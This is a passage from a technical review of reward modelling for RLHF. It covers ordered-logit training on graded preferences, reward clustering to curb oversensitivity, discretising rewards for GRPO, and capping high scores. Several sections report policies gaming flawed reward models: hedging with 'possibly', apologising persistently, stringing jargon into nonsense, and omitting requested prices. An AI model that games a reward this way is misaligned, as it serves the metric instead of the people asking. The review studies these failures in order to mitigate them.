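Seven labels require six thresholds. Suppose these are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the first answer scores 2 points more than the second. The model then gives "significantly better" a probability of 27%, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20%, "about equal" 11% and the three "worse" labels 8% combined. With three labels and thresholds at $-\log\lambda$ and $\log\lambda$, the model is identical to the Rao-Kupper model.

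Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. A second version treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the losses, so a prediction that is wrong by three levels has a larger loss than one that is wrong by one.

Afsharrad and colleagues also compare symmetric thresholds, like those in the example, with free thresholds, which can take any position. They prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two answers merely reverses the label. Free thresholds would be useful if, for example, annotators tended to favour whichever answer they read first.

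### Why the scale runs away

If the reward model can place every training pair in the correct interval, no finite scores and thresholds minimise the loss. In the example, a difference of 2 falls between the thresholds 1.5 and 3, so the correct label is "better", and the model gives it a probability of 35%. Multiplying all scores and thresholds by 10 leaves the difference in the same interval, now between 15 and 30, but raises the probability to 99.3%. Larger multipliers bring the probability closer to 100%, but the model doesn't get any more labels right.

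Labels that the model can't fit counteract this growth. If an annotator had marked the same pair as "slightly better", multiplying by 10 would reduce that label's probability from 20% to 0.7%. Enough such labels would keep the scale finite, but a large network trained for several passes over the data can fit most of its training labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues stop this growth by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. The penalty also limits the scores, because large scores would no longer match the thresholds. Thresholds and scores kept growing throughout training without the penalty, whereas with it the thresholds settled and average scores on new pairs stayed roughly between −2 and 2. The developer's choice of penalty therefore affects the unit of the reward, which matters later if the policy's reward is weighed against a fixed KL penalty.

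### Results on two benchmarks

In the main experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, giving six combinations of model and dataset. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which includes subtle errors and misleading differences in style. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the six combinations and the number in which it came first.

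| Method | RewardBench | Times best | RM-Bench | Times best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 0 | 62.8% | 1 |
| Weight | 76.8% | 2 | 62.0% | 0 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 1 | 59.9% | 0 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 78.5% | 3 | 63.8% | 4 |
| Ordered logit, free thresholds | 75.1% | 0 | 60.1% | 0 |
| Sum over thresholds | 75.3% | 0 | 60.7% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit had the best average on both benchmarks, but it led the best older method by only 1 to 2 points. The results varied a lot between combinations of model and training data. On RewardBench, it was 4.1 points ahead of the best older method with Llama but 3.9 points behind with Zephyr, when both models were trained on HelpSteer2. Afsharrad and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so chance may explain much of these differences.

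All six methods use the strength of preferences, so the table can't show how much that information adds. For Llama on HelpSteer2, Afsharrad and colleagues also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model using only the direction of each preference. It misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, compared with 282 for the symmetric ordered logit. The ordered logit's improvement is substantial, but it comes from one model and one dataset.

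They also report that the average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs is 0.50 for the ordered logit, 87% lower than the Bradley-Terry model's 3.83, and conclude that the remaining errors are mostly close calls. However, the two models' scores are on different scales, because only the ordered logit has a penalty that keeps its scores small. Dividing all of the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 8 would reduce its average gap to 0.48 without correcting any errors. A fair comparison would first put both sets of scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's scores by its typical gap on correctly ranked pairs.

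An ordered logit also predicts which label an annotator will choose. On validation data from HelpSteer3, the Llama model predicted the exact label about 55% of the time and was within one level about 85% of the time. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, these figures were 30% and 73%. Being within one level is a lenient standard when there are only seven levels. If most annotators chose labels between "slightly worse" and "slightly better", a model that always predicted "about equal" would also score well by that standard.

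Fitting thresholds to a finished reward model worked less well. When Afsharrad and colleagues did this for models trained with the three older losses, at most 49% of predictions on the HelpSteer2 test set were within one level. They conclude that a model must learn scores and thresholds together. But they fitted these thresholds to the same pairs the reward models had trained on, where score gaps tend to be larger than on new pairs. For the model with weighted losses, 69% of predictions were within one level on training pairs, compared with 37% on test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on pairs the model hadn't seen might have brought more test predictions within one level.

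### What "slightly better" means

Liu and colleagues' method requires each label to stand for a fixed probability, so they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the first answer. Annotators would then have to estimate other people's opinions instead of reporting their own.

Without such an instruction, people are likely to report how large the improvement seems instead. For example, nearly everyone will prefer an answer with a typo corrected but call it only "slightly better", so the labels average 0.75 when the true preference is close to 1. On a controversial question, half the annotators may find the first answer "significantly better" and the other half "significantly worse". The labels then average 0.5, as they should, but are as noisy as binary labels.

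Learned thresholds remove the need for fixed probabilities. If all annotators exaggerate in the same way, the thresholds can move outwards to compensate. They can't compensate when some annotators exaggerate and others understate, because all annotators share one set of thresholds.

The typo is a problem for the ordered logit too, because the model derives both the strength of a preference and the amount of disagreement from the same score difference. With the thresholds in the earlier example, the probability of "slightly better" is at most 24% for any score difference. A wider interval would raise this limit, but the same interval would apply to every pair, including those on which annotators disagree.

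Any fixed misreading of the labels also limits the benefit of finer scales, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. If labels have variance $v$ and bias $b$, the typical error of an average of $n$ labels is $\sqrt{b^2 + v/n}$. For the earlier pair with a true preference of 0.8, suppose that two-level labels have no bias, three-level labels average 0.02 too high and five-level labels average 0.06 too high. These biases are invented for illustration. The typical errors are then as follows.

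| Labels averaged | Two levels | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.060 |

The five-level form is best for small samples, the three-level form at 100 labels and the two-level form at 1,000. Using more levels therefore helps only while noise is the larger source of error. Developers rarely collect 100 labels for one pair, but a reward model combines evidence from thousands of similar pairs, and a misreading shared by all of them won't average out.

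How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. A bias that turns 0.8 into 0.86 exaggerates the gap but keeps the better answer ahead, so it would barely affect a test that counts correct rankings. It could still affect policy training, where the relative sizes of the gaps influence how strongly each answer is reinforced.

There is little direct evidence on whether bias grows with the number of levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* asserts that annotators become less consistent on finer scales but doesn't test it, and inconsistency could mean more noise rather than more bias. Afsharrad and colleagues tested the effect of noise by moving labels one level up or down at random. When they moved every label, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. But shifts in both directions mostly cancel out, so this shows resistance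 to noise and doesn't show resistance to bias. A direct test would have large groups of people judge the same pairs on scales with two, three and five levels, and check whether the average labels agree.

### Graded scores from plain comparisons

The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* can learn from plain comparisons, so it avoids the problem of interpreting graded labels. Its levels are in its output, which it produces by prompting a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 9 and taking the probabilities it assigns to the nine digits. The range stops at 9 because the usual tokenisers split larger numbers into several tokens, so their probabilities would take more computation.

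For a preferred answer with score distribution $p_c$ and a rejected answer with distribution $p_r$, training maximises the probability that a score drawn from the first is higher than one drawn from the second:

$$P = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s)\sum_{t<s} p_r(t)$$

If the preferred answer gets a 6 or an 8 with equal probability, and the rejected one a 5 or a 7, then $P$ is 0.75. A tie counts as a failure, so $P$ is 0 for two answers that are both certain to get a 7. Training therefore moves preferred answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. The fixed range keeps scores from growing without limit, as Bradley-Terry scores can, but they can still collect at the two ends.

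The final reward is the expected score. Using the most probable digit instead reduced accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties. With the expected score, replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1% on each of four benchmarks. Learning a distribution thus improved ranking modestly, even without graded labels.

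As with Bradley-Terry scores, comparisons alone don't fix the zero point. Moving both distributions in the example down by one level would leave $P$ at 0.75. The prompt gives the levels some absolute meaning by describing 1 to 3 as bad, 4 to 6 as normal and 7 to 9 as good. Experts chose 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, and after training on comparisons, the model generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5.

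To fix the scale more firmly, the researchers added labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual answers and trained the model to put its probability in the matching third of the scale. The exact boundaries made little difference. Using a 0–9 scale with a "normal" band narrower than the other two changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The quality of the labels seems to matter more. For general data, OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels, and people corrected the labels for answers they could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. With these labels, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. For role-playing conversations, six human experts assigned the labels, and the researchers kept only those on which at least two experts agreed. For these conversations, a smaller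 model's overall score rose from 68.1% to 70.2%. A Bradley-Terry model that used the same labels as weights scored 67.9%, and one that ignored them scored 66.3%.

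## Reward models that separate equally good answers

A reward model with continuous scores can give equally good answers very different rewards. In an example from Viswanathan and colleagues, a reward model from Skywork, a leading public family, gave correct answers to a question about Wimbledon scores from about −1 to −19. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, a gap of 18 means odds of about 66 million to one that a judge will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

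They call this fault oversensitivity. A policy trained on such scores picks up whatever feature produced the gap, such as length or phrasing.

Even a small gap between the scores of equally good answers can do harm, because GRPO magnifies it when dividing by the spread of the group's scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports the same problem, which it calls "illusory advantage", in training image generators, where reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images from one prompt.

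Further training of the reward model can widen the gap between the scores of equally good answers. In a case from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the answers "color cinematography" and "color motion-picture photography" mean the same thing but scored 7.719 and 7.469. This gap corresponds to only a 56% chance that a judge will prefer the first. One method of updating a reward model treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as a new preference pair. Bradley-Terry training then pushes the two scores further apart, which the model can only do by relying on wording. The paper's alternative compares each score with an anchor value, here 5.375. Both answers score above the anchor, so training treats both as good and doesn't favor one over the other.

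### Measuring oversensitivity

Tests of reward models usually contain only pairs in which one response is better, so they can't detect oversensitivity. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore use two measures. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response, $r$ its reward, and ε a tolerance below which two rewards count as equal. Then

$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\bigl(r(a) - r(b) > \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\bigr)$$

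$$\text{specificity} = P\bigl(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\bigr)$$

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. The terms resemble those for medical tests, where specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.

Accuracy over all pairs is the average of accuracy on unequal pairs and accuracy on equal pairs, weighted by the share of each. Suppose 30% of the pairs that a policy produces are equally good. A reward model that orders every unequal pair correctly but never gives a tie will be 100% accurate on a test without equal pairs, and 70% accurate on the policy's own responses.

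Viswanathan and colleagues summarise a reward model by averaging its discriminative ability and its specificity. With no tolerance, a perfect ranker that never gives a tie scores 0.5, and so does a useless model that gives every response the same score. The average therefore weights both kinds of error equally, and a developer who cares more about correct order might choose different weights.

### What a well-placed threshold can do

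The theoretical argument for discrete rewards starts from a simple case in which responses are either good or bad, and each score is the true quality plus random noise. On a scale where bad responses have a true quality of 0 and good ones 1, suppose the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Bad responses then score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5, so the raw scores always rank a good response above a bad one.

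For two equally good responses, the difference $t$ between their scores has the triangular density $1-|t|$ on the interval from −1 to 1. The probability that it lies within ε is

$$\int_{-\epsilon}^{\epsilon}(1-|t|)\,dt = 2\epsilon - \epsilon^2$$

For a good response and a bad one, the difference is $1+t$. It fails to exceed ε when $t \le \epsilon - 1$, which has probability $\epsilon^2/2$, so discriminative ability is $1-\epsilon^2/2$. The average of the two measures is

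$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(2\epsilon-\epsilon^2) + \left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\right)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon - \tfrac{3}{4}\epsilon^2$$

With the raw scores, the average of specificity and discriminative ability is largest at a tolerance of ε = 2/3, where specificity is 8/9, discriminative ability is 7/9 and the average is 5/6. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the scores gives every good response a reward of 1 and every bad one a reward of 0, so both measures equal 1.

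The comparison favors the raw scores in one respect, because it ignores reward differences within the tolerance ε, whereas GRPO responds to every difference. With ε at zero, the raw average is 1/2.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that true quality falls into a few classes, that the noise is smaller than half the step between them, and that the designer knows where the threshold belongs. If the threshold is off by $x$ steps, some responses from one class end up on the wrong side. With equal numbers of good and bad responses, discriminative ability becomes $1-x$ and specificity becomes $1-x+x^2$.

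| Threshold's error, in steps | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

If the threshold is misplaced by more than about 0.18 steps, it does worse than the raw scores at their best tolerance. The designer must therefore know the right position fairly precisely, and that position can differ from prompt to prompt because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero.

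Thresholds in practice can be much further off. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training with rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. A pass/fail reward credited only 21 of 6,000 responses. Responses with rubric scores as high as 0.92 out of 1 received no reward, the same as the worst ones.

With noise from a bell curve, good and bad scores overlap and no threshold can separate them perfectly. Let ρ be the step divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A threshold halfway between the two class averages then gives

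$$\text{discriminative ability} = \Phi(\rho/2)^2, \qquad \text{specificity} = 1 - 2\,\Phi(\rho/2)\,\Phi(-\rho/2)$$

If the step is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the outcomes with no tolerance are as follows.

| Reward | Good above bad | Good and bad tie | Bad above good | Equal responses tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 92.1% | 0% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Threshold at the midpoint | 70.8% | 26.7% | 2.5% | 73.3% |

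The threshold loses about a fifth of the correct orderings, mostly to ties, but it also makes reversals rarer. This can be worthwhile in policy training because a reversal rewards the worse response, while a tie favors neither.

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the midpoint threshold has a higher average than the raw scores at every noise level and every tolerance below one step. The advantage falls to only about 0.012 when ρ is 1.2 and the tolerance approaches a full step, and it disappears as the noise goes to zero. The proof assumes that the noise is equally large for good and bad responses.

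Neither version of the theory covers quality that varies continuously, as essay quality may. Any threshold will then separate some nearly equal essays and group together others that clearly differ.

### Reward clustering

A developer doesn't normally know the thresholds, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate groups of equally good responses from the scores themselves. Their method, reward clustering, works with an existing reward model and needs no further training, unlike an ordered logit, which learns its thresholds from graded labels. It has four steps for the responses to each prompt:

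1. Score each response several times with dropout, which randomly switches off a small part of the network. The standard deviation of these scores estimates how uncertain the reward model is. The experiments use four passes and switch off 2% each time.
2. For each pair of responses, calculate the probability that their true rewards lie within a distance Δ of each other.
3. Build clusters by complete linkage, which puts responses together only if every pair among them is similar enough. Here every pair must have a probability above a limit $p^*$.
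4. Order the clusters by their average score and use each cluster's rank as the reward for all its members.

For responses with scores $r_i$ and $r_j$ and estimated standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the probability in step 2 is

$$P(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta-(r_i-r_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta-(r_i-r_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

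The four answers A, B, C and D have scores of 2.1, 1.4, −0.6 and −0.9. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.3 and Δ is 1, the probability is 95% for C and D, 76% for A and B, and below 1% for every other pair. With $p^*$ at 0.8, only C and D merge, and the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 1. With $p^*$ at 0.6, A and B also merge, and the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1.

GRPO treats the four smaller scores of 0.21, 0.14, −0.06 and −0.09 exactly like the original ones. Clustering also solves this problem. If Δ is 1 and the uncertainty is unchanged, all four scores belong to one cluster and the policy learns nothing from them.

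The ranks also discard the distances between clusters. In the three-cluster version, the gap of 0.7 between A and B and the gap of 2.0 between B and C both become 1. B's advantage under GRPO falls from 0.70 to 0.30, although nothing suggested that the large gap below B was noise.

Complete linkage prevents a chain of small gaps from joining very different responses, but it can treat equal gaps differently. If three responses have precise scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and Δ is 1, the middle response is close enough to both of the others, but they are too far from each other. The middle response can therefore join only one of them, even though both gaps are 0.8.

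The developer still has to choose Δ in the units of each reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues used 10 for two Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM, after checking 13 prompts that they wrote and labelled themselves. That is a small sample for choosing a setting that determines which score differences are kept. Even a Δ of 10 would not fully fix the Wimbledon example, because answers that score −1 and −19 are too far apart to share a cluster.

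### Results on questions with several correct answers

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, includes a set of prompts called Ties, each with one or more correct responses and at least three incorrect ones. Accuracy makes up 60% of the standard score for Ties and requires every correct response to score higher than every incorrect one. The other 40% depends on the margin between the lowest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one, which must exceed the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct responses, so that a policy gains more from giving a correct answer than from choosing a particular correct answer.

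This test still permits large gaps between correct responses if the gap to the incorrect ones is larger. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measured discriminative ability and specificity on the same prompts, counting two rewards as equal when they differed by no more than 10% of the spread for that prompt. They compared clustering with three simpler methods: clipping the most extreme 20% of scores, averaging four scores obtained with dropout, and giving each response one of two rewards depending on whether it scores above the median. Each cell shows discriminative ability and then specificity, in percent.

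| Treatment | Skywork V1 | Skywork V2 | GRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 99.2 / 42.4 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 97.0 / 41.4 | 93.3 / 35.4 |
| Clipping | 99.0 / 44.2 | 98.0 / 43.4 | 92.9 / 33.9 | 93.0 / 33.1 |
| Averaging | 99.2 / 42.2 | 98.1 / 44.2 | 94.7 / 32.0 | 93.6 / 34.8 |
| Median threshold | 67.6 / 60.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 |
| Clustering | 97.4 / 52.5 | 96.0 / 50.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

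Clustering has the highest average of specificity and discriminative ability for all four reward models. The improvement over raw scores ranges from 1.5 points for Skywork V2 to 11.4 points for GRM. GRM's specificity nearly doubles, but its discriminative ability falls by 14 points.

The simpler treatments fail for different reasons. Averaging removes some random variation from dropout, but the score is still continuous and still has the reward model's biases. Clipping creates ties only at the ends of the scale. The median threshold creates many ties, but it always puts half the responses above the threshold, even if only one response is correct.

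Part of the measured oversensitivity may be legitimate. The calculation treats all incorrect responses to a prompt as equally bad, even though one can be much closer to the truth than another.

On RewardBench 2's own measures, clustering looks much worse. It lowers the standard score for every reward model, from 67.7% to 45.1% for GRM. Accuracy requires every correct response to score higher than every incorrect one, so a single tie between the two kinds fails a prompt. GRM's accuracy drops from 83.3% to 35.3%, which means clustering undid a complete separation on about half the prompts. The margin improves for three of the four models but falls from 46.1% to 40.2% for Skywork V2.

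The average for Skywork V1 stayed between 70.7% and 70.9% with 3, 4, 8 or 12 dropout passes. But this test can't have used the same settings as the main one, because its specificity with four passes was 43.6% instead of 52.5%. At the settings it did use, clustering barely changes the raw scores, so the number of passes could hardly have affected the average. It remains unclear how much the uncertainty estimate adds to a simple rule that merges scores less than Δ apart.

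### The hedging experiment

Higher specificity is useful only if it leads to better policies. To test whether it does, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. They wanted policies to follow checkable instructions, but they made the reward models also prefer hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe" to intensifiers such as "very" and "absolutely".

In one experiment, responses sampled from the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were sorted by whether they followed the instruction and whether they hedged. Most training pairs contrasted a correct response with an incorrect one in the same tone. The rest contrasted a hedged response with an equally correct confident one and labelled the hedged one as better. These spurious pairs made up 10% of one dataset and 20% of another. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on either dataset rewarded both correctness and hedging.

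Policies trained on the raw scores followed instructions better at first and then got worse. With 20% spurious pairs, they hedged increasingly at the expense of correctness. When given a riddle about something that is easy to get into but hard to get out of, the policy at step 32 answered that it was a casino, or possibly a nightclub or a bar. By step 112, it was inserting "possibly" throughout a rambling answer. The policy trained with clustered rewards still hedged a little, but its answer stopped changing after step 64.

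When 10% of the pairs were spurious, the raw scores did less damage and clipping worked well. At 20%, clipping failed badly, but clustering still limited the hedging and preserved correctness. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping sacrifices the main goal when the unwanted preference is strong.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model adds 4 points for correctness and 1.5 for hedging. Correct responses then score 5.5 with hedging and 4 without, and incorrect ones score 1.5 and 0. A cap at 4 would remove the benefit of hedging for correct responses, and clustering with a Δ of 2 would remove it for incorrect ones too. If hedging added 3 points instead, the four scores would be 7, 4, 3 and 0, and a cap at 3 would give an incorrect hedged response the same reward as a correct one.

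Clustering isn't safe in that case either. With a Δ of 2, it would merge the score of 4 for a correct confident response with the score of 3 for an incorrect hedged one, and would still reward hedging. Clustering helps only when the unwanted gaps are smaller than Δ and the gaps that reflect real differences in quality are larger.

A continuous reward can fail in a similar way outside a planned experiment. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained on the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Rounding might not have helped, because the reward gave credit for the wrong thing.

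*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examines five strong reward models and finds biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence, answer order and the styles of particular models. Dropout may not reveal such biases, because a reward model that always adds points for length may do so on every pass, and the passes will then agree. The hedging experiment succeeded because the bias was small relative to the effect of correctness, not because the method identified it as a bias.

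### Training with real reward models

In their main training experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues used the four public reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt. Half of the 60,000 prompts were real user requests. The other half came from datasets with checkable answers, but training didn't use the checks. They tried two KL penalty strengths, ran each setting with three random seeds, and tested the policies on mathematics problems (MATH and GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval).

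Clustering improved the result by more than the reported error in 10 of the 24 comparisons with raw rewards, and the other 14 differences were within error. The table shows the results on MATH, where the untrained model solved 47.2% of problems. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

| Reward model | KL penalty β | Raw scores | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
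| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Clustering helped most where training on raw scores had made the policy much worse than the untrained model. It prevented most of this damage, but with ArmoRM and with GRM at the lower penalty, the policy still ended below 47.2%. Clustering had raised specificity least for the two Skywork models, and with them the policy gained little or nothing on MATH. This pattern fits the idea that oversensitivity makes a reward model less useful for training a policy, though four reward models are too few to establish it.

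Viswanathan and colleagues report no regressions, but with Skywork V2 and the higher penalty, the average fell from 51.6% to 33.4%. Two runs near 50% and one near zero would produce almost exactly the reported average and standard deviation. The failed policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the problem. The drop counts as "within error" only because this failure made the error so large. Viswanathan and colleagues note that policies trained on raw scores sometimes failed in the same way, so clustering may not have caused the failure.

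Three runs per setting give weak evidence about any single comparison. If the one-standard-deviation ranges of two averages just touch, the difference has a p-value of about 0.07. Ten improvements out of 24 are still far more than chance would normally produce, but the comparisons aren't independent, because the results on all three test sets come from the same policies.

The experiment covers only one base model and one training algorithm. It also compares clustering only with raw scores, so it can't show whether a simpler treatment would have worked as well. Clustering increased training time by about 15% because it required extra passes through the reward model. No independent group appears to have published a replication or a rebuttal.

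### Other ways to treat small gaps

Besides clustering, a developer can keep GRPO from magnifying near-ties by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) does this and multiplies the result by 6. Standard GRPO gives the top response an advantage of 1.22 both in a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and in a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. With the paper's method, the top response's advantage is 3 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

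This requires no extra work and preserves small but real differences in proportion to their size. However, it doesn't create ties, so a small bias still slightly influences every update. It also doesn't help with the Wimbledon answers, where the meaningless gap is large.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains the reward model to enlarge the score gaps within a group. It argues that noise can exceed the true difference between similar responses, and that larger gaps help the policy reinforce the slightly better one. The added training term has no effect when all scores are identical, and differences due to noise should average out over many groups.

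The better approach depends on what produces the small gaps. Enlarging gaps that come from random errors makes training noisier but doesn't push the policy in a particular direction, whereas enlarging those that come from a bias strengthens the bias. The biases that Fein and colleagues measured are a reason to be cautious about enlarging gaps.

### What merging can lose

Any method that merges rewards will sometimes hide a real difference. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that this could slow learning and lower the best performance a policy reaches, because GRPO learns from variation in reward.

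Some evidence suggests that a policy can learn without most of the fine detail in its reward. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained agents on multi-turn tasks with a partial-credit reward. Reducing this reward to three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of its advantage over a pass/fail reward. Most of the benefit came from having some difference in reward between attempts that all failed.

*CoRPO* (2025) raised the average score over 16 attempts per problem from 0.37 to 0.56 by replacing whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 with a coarser scale of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The score for the best of the 16 attempts fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83, possibly because the answers were less varied. The gap between −1 and 1 is twice as wide as the other gaps, so having fewer levels may not explain the whole improvement.

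A developer can check whether ties hide real differences by having a judge compare the tied responses directly. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions, found 847 groups in which every response received the same reward. A judge compared tied responses in both orders and found usable preferences in 90 of these groups, or about 11%. The longer response won 60 of the 120 accepted comparisons and the shorter one won the other 60, so the judge showed no overall preference for length. In the remaining 89% of groups, either the responses were equally good or the judge could not detect the difference.

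## Capping and squashing a learned reward

Developers can cap or squash a learned reward to limit the influence of very high scores, which are often the least reliable ones a reward model gives. Merging near-ties keeps small, meaningless score differences from affecting the policy, but it does little about very high scores.

### Why the highest scores mislead

Choosing responses for their high scores also selects for error, and more so where the reward model is less accurate. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses that score 4 then have an average quality of 2 and an average error of 2. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead, responses that score 4 have an average quality of only 0.8 and an average error of 3.2. The reward model is likely to be less accurate near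 the top of the score range, because the starting model rarely writes excellent responses and the training data contain few of them.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. If the relationship between the two parts differs between the preference data and the setting where the reward is used, training can favour outputs that score high only on the spurious part. The paper constructs a case where this lowers the share of acceptable outputs, even though the reward predicted preferences well in the training data.

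*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. One wrong answer to a mathematics problem scored higher than 99.8% of all the responses. The answer was long and full of reasoning steps, but it ignored the required format. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had learned to give apologies high scores. The policy apologised persistently until training collapsed.

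Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe two more examples in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. One policy was asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and strung technical and astronomical words together into nonsense. Another, when asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

Fu and colleagues also checked where the scores stop being informative. They converted each score into the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the response to one from the starting model, and compared these probabilities with the verdicts of another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed fairly well up to a predicted probability of about 0.8, which is a lead of only 1.4 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Agreement weakened at higher probabilities.

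### Errors with heavy tails

The usual protection against mistakenly high scores is a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. The error is heavy-tailed if

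$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

which means that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential function would allow. A bell curve has light tails, while incomes and stock-market returns have heavy ones.

Their main theorem applies to any starting policy whose rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε above zero, there is another policy with an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε. The theorem requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as it normally does for language models, but it doesn't require error and quality to be independent.

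The proof raises the probability of a reward above some high value t to c/t, where c is a constant, and leaves everything else in proportion. This raises the average reward by at least about c. The KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,P(X>t)}$$

and shrinks to zero as t grows. The table shows the cost of raising the average reward by 15 when the rewards follow two different distributions.

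| Probability of a reward above x | Change in the policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 1% of responses score above 1,000 | 0.15 |
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 0.001% of responses score above 1,000,000 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-x}$ (light tail) | The change with the lowest divergence | 12.2 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can leave almost all its responses unchanged and get its entire gain in reward from a few that are vastly overrated. If true quality is light-tailed, average quality stays close to where it started or falls, while the average reward can grow without limit.

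Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the average quality of the best policy without limit if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution.

This result depends on errors being independent of quality, which is probably not true of real reward models. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard bell curve, and the reward model makes errors only on responses with quality between −1 and 1. Errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores all go to these mediocre responses. The average quality of the highest-scoring responses approaches 1 in the limit, not 0 as the paper states, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest errors to reach a given score. It still cannot exceed 1.

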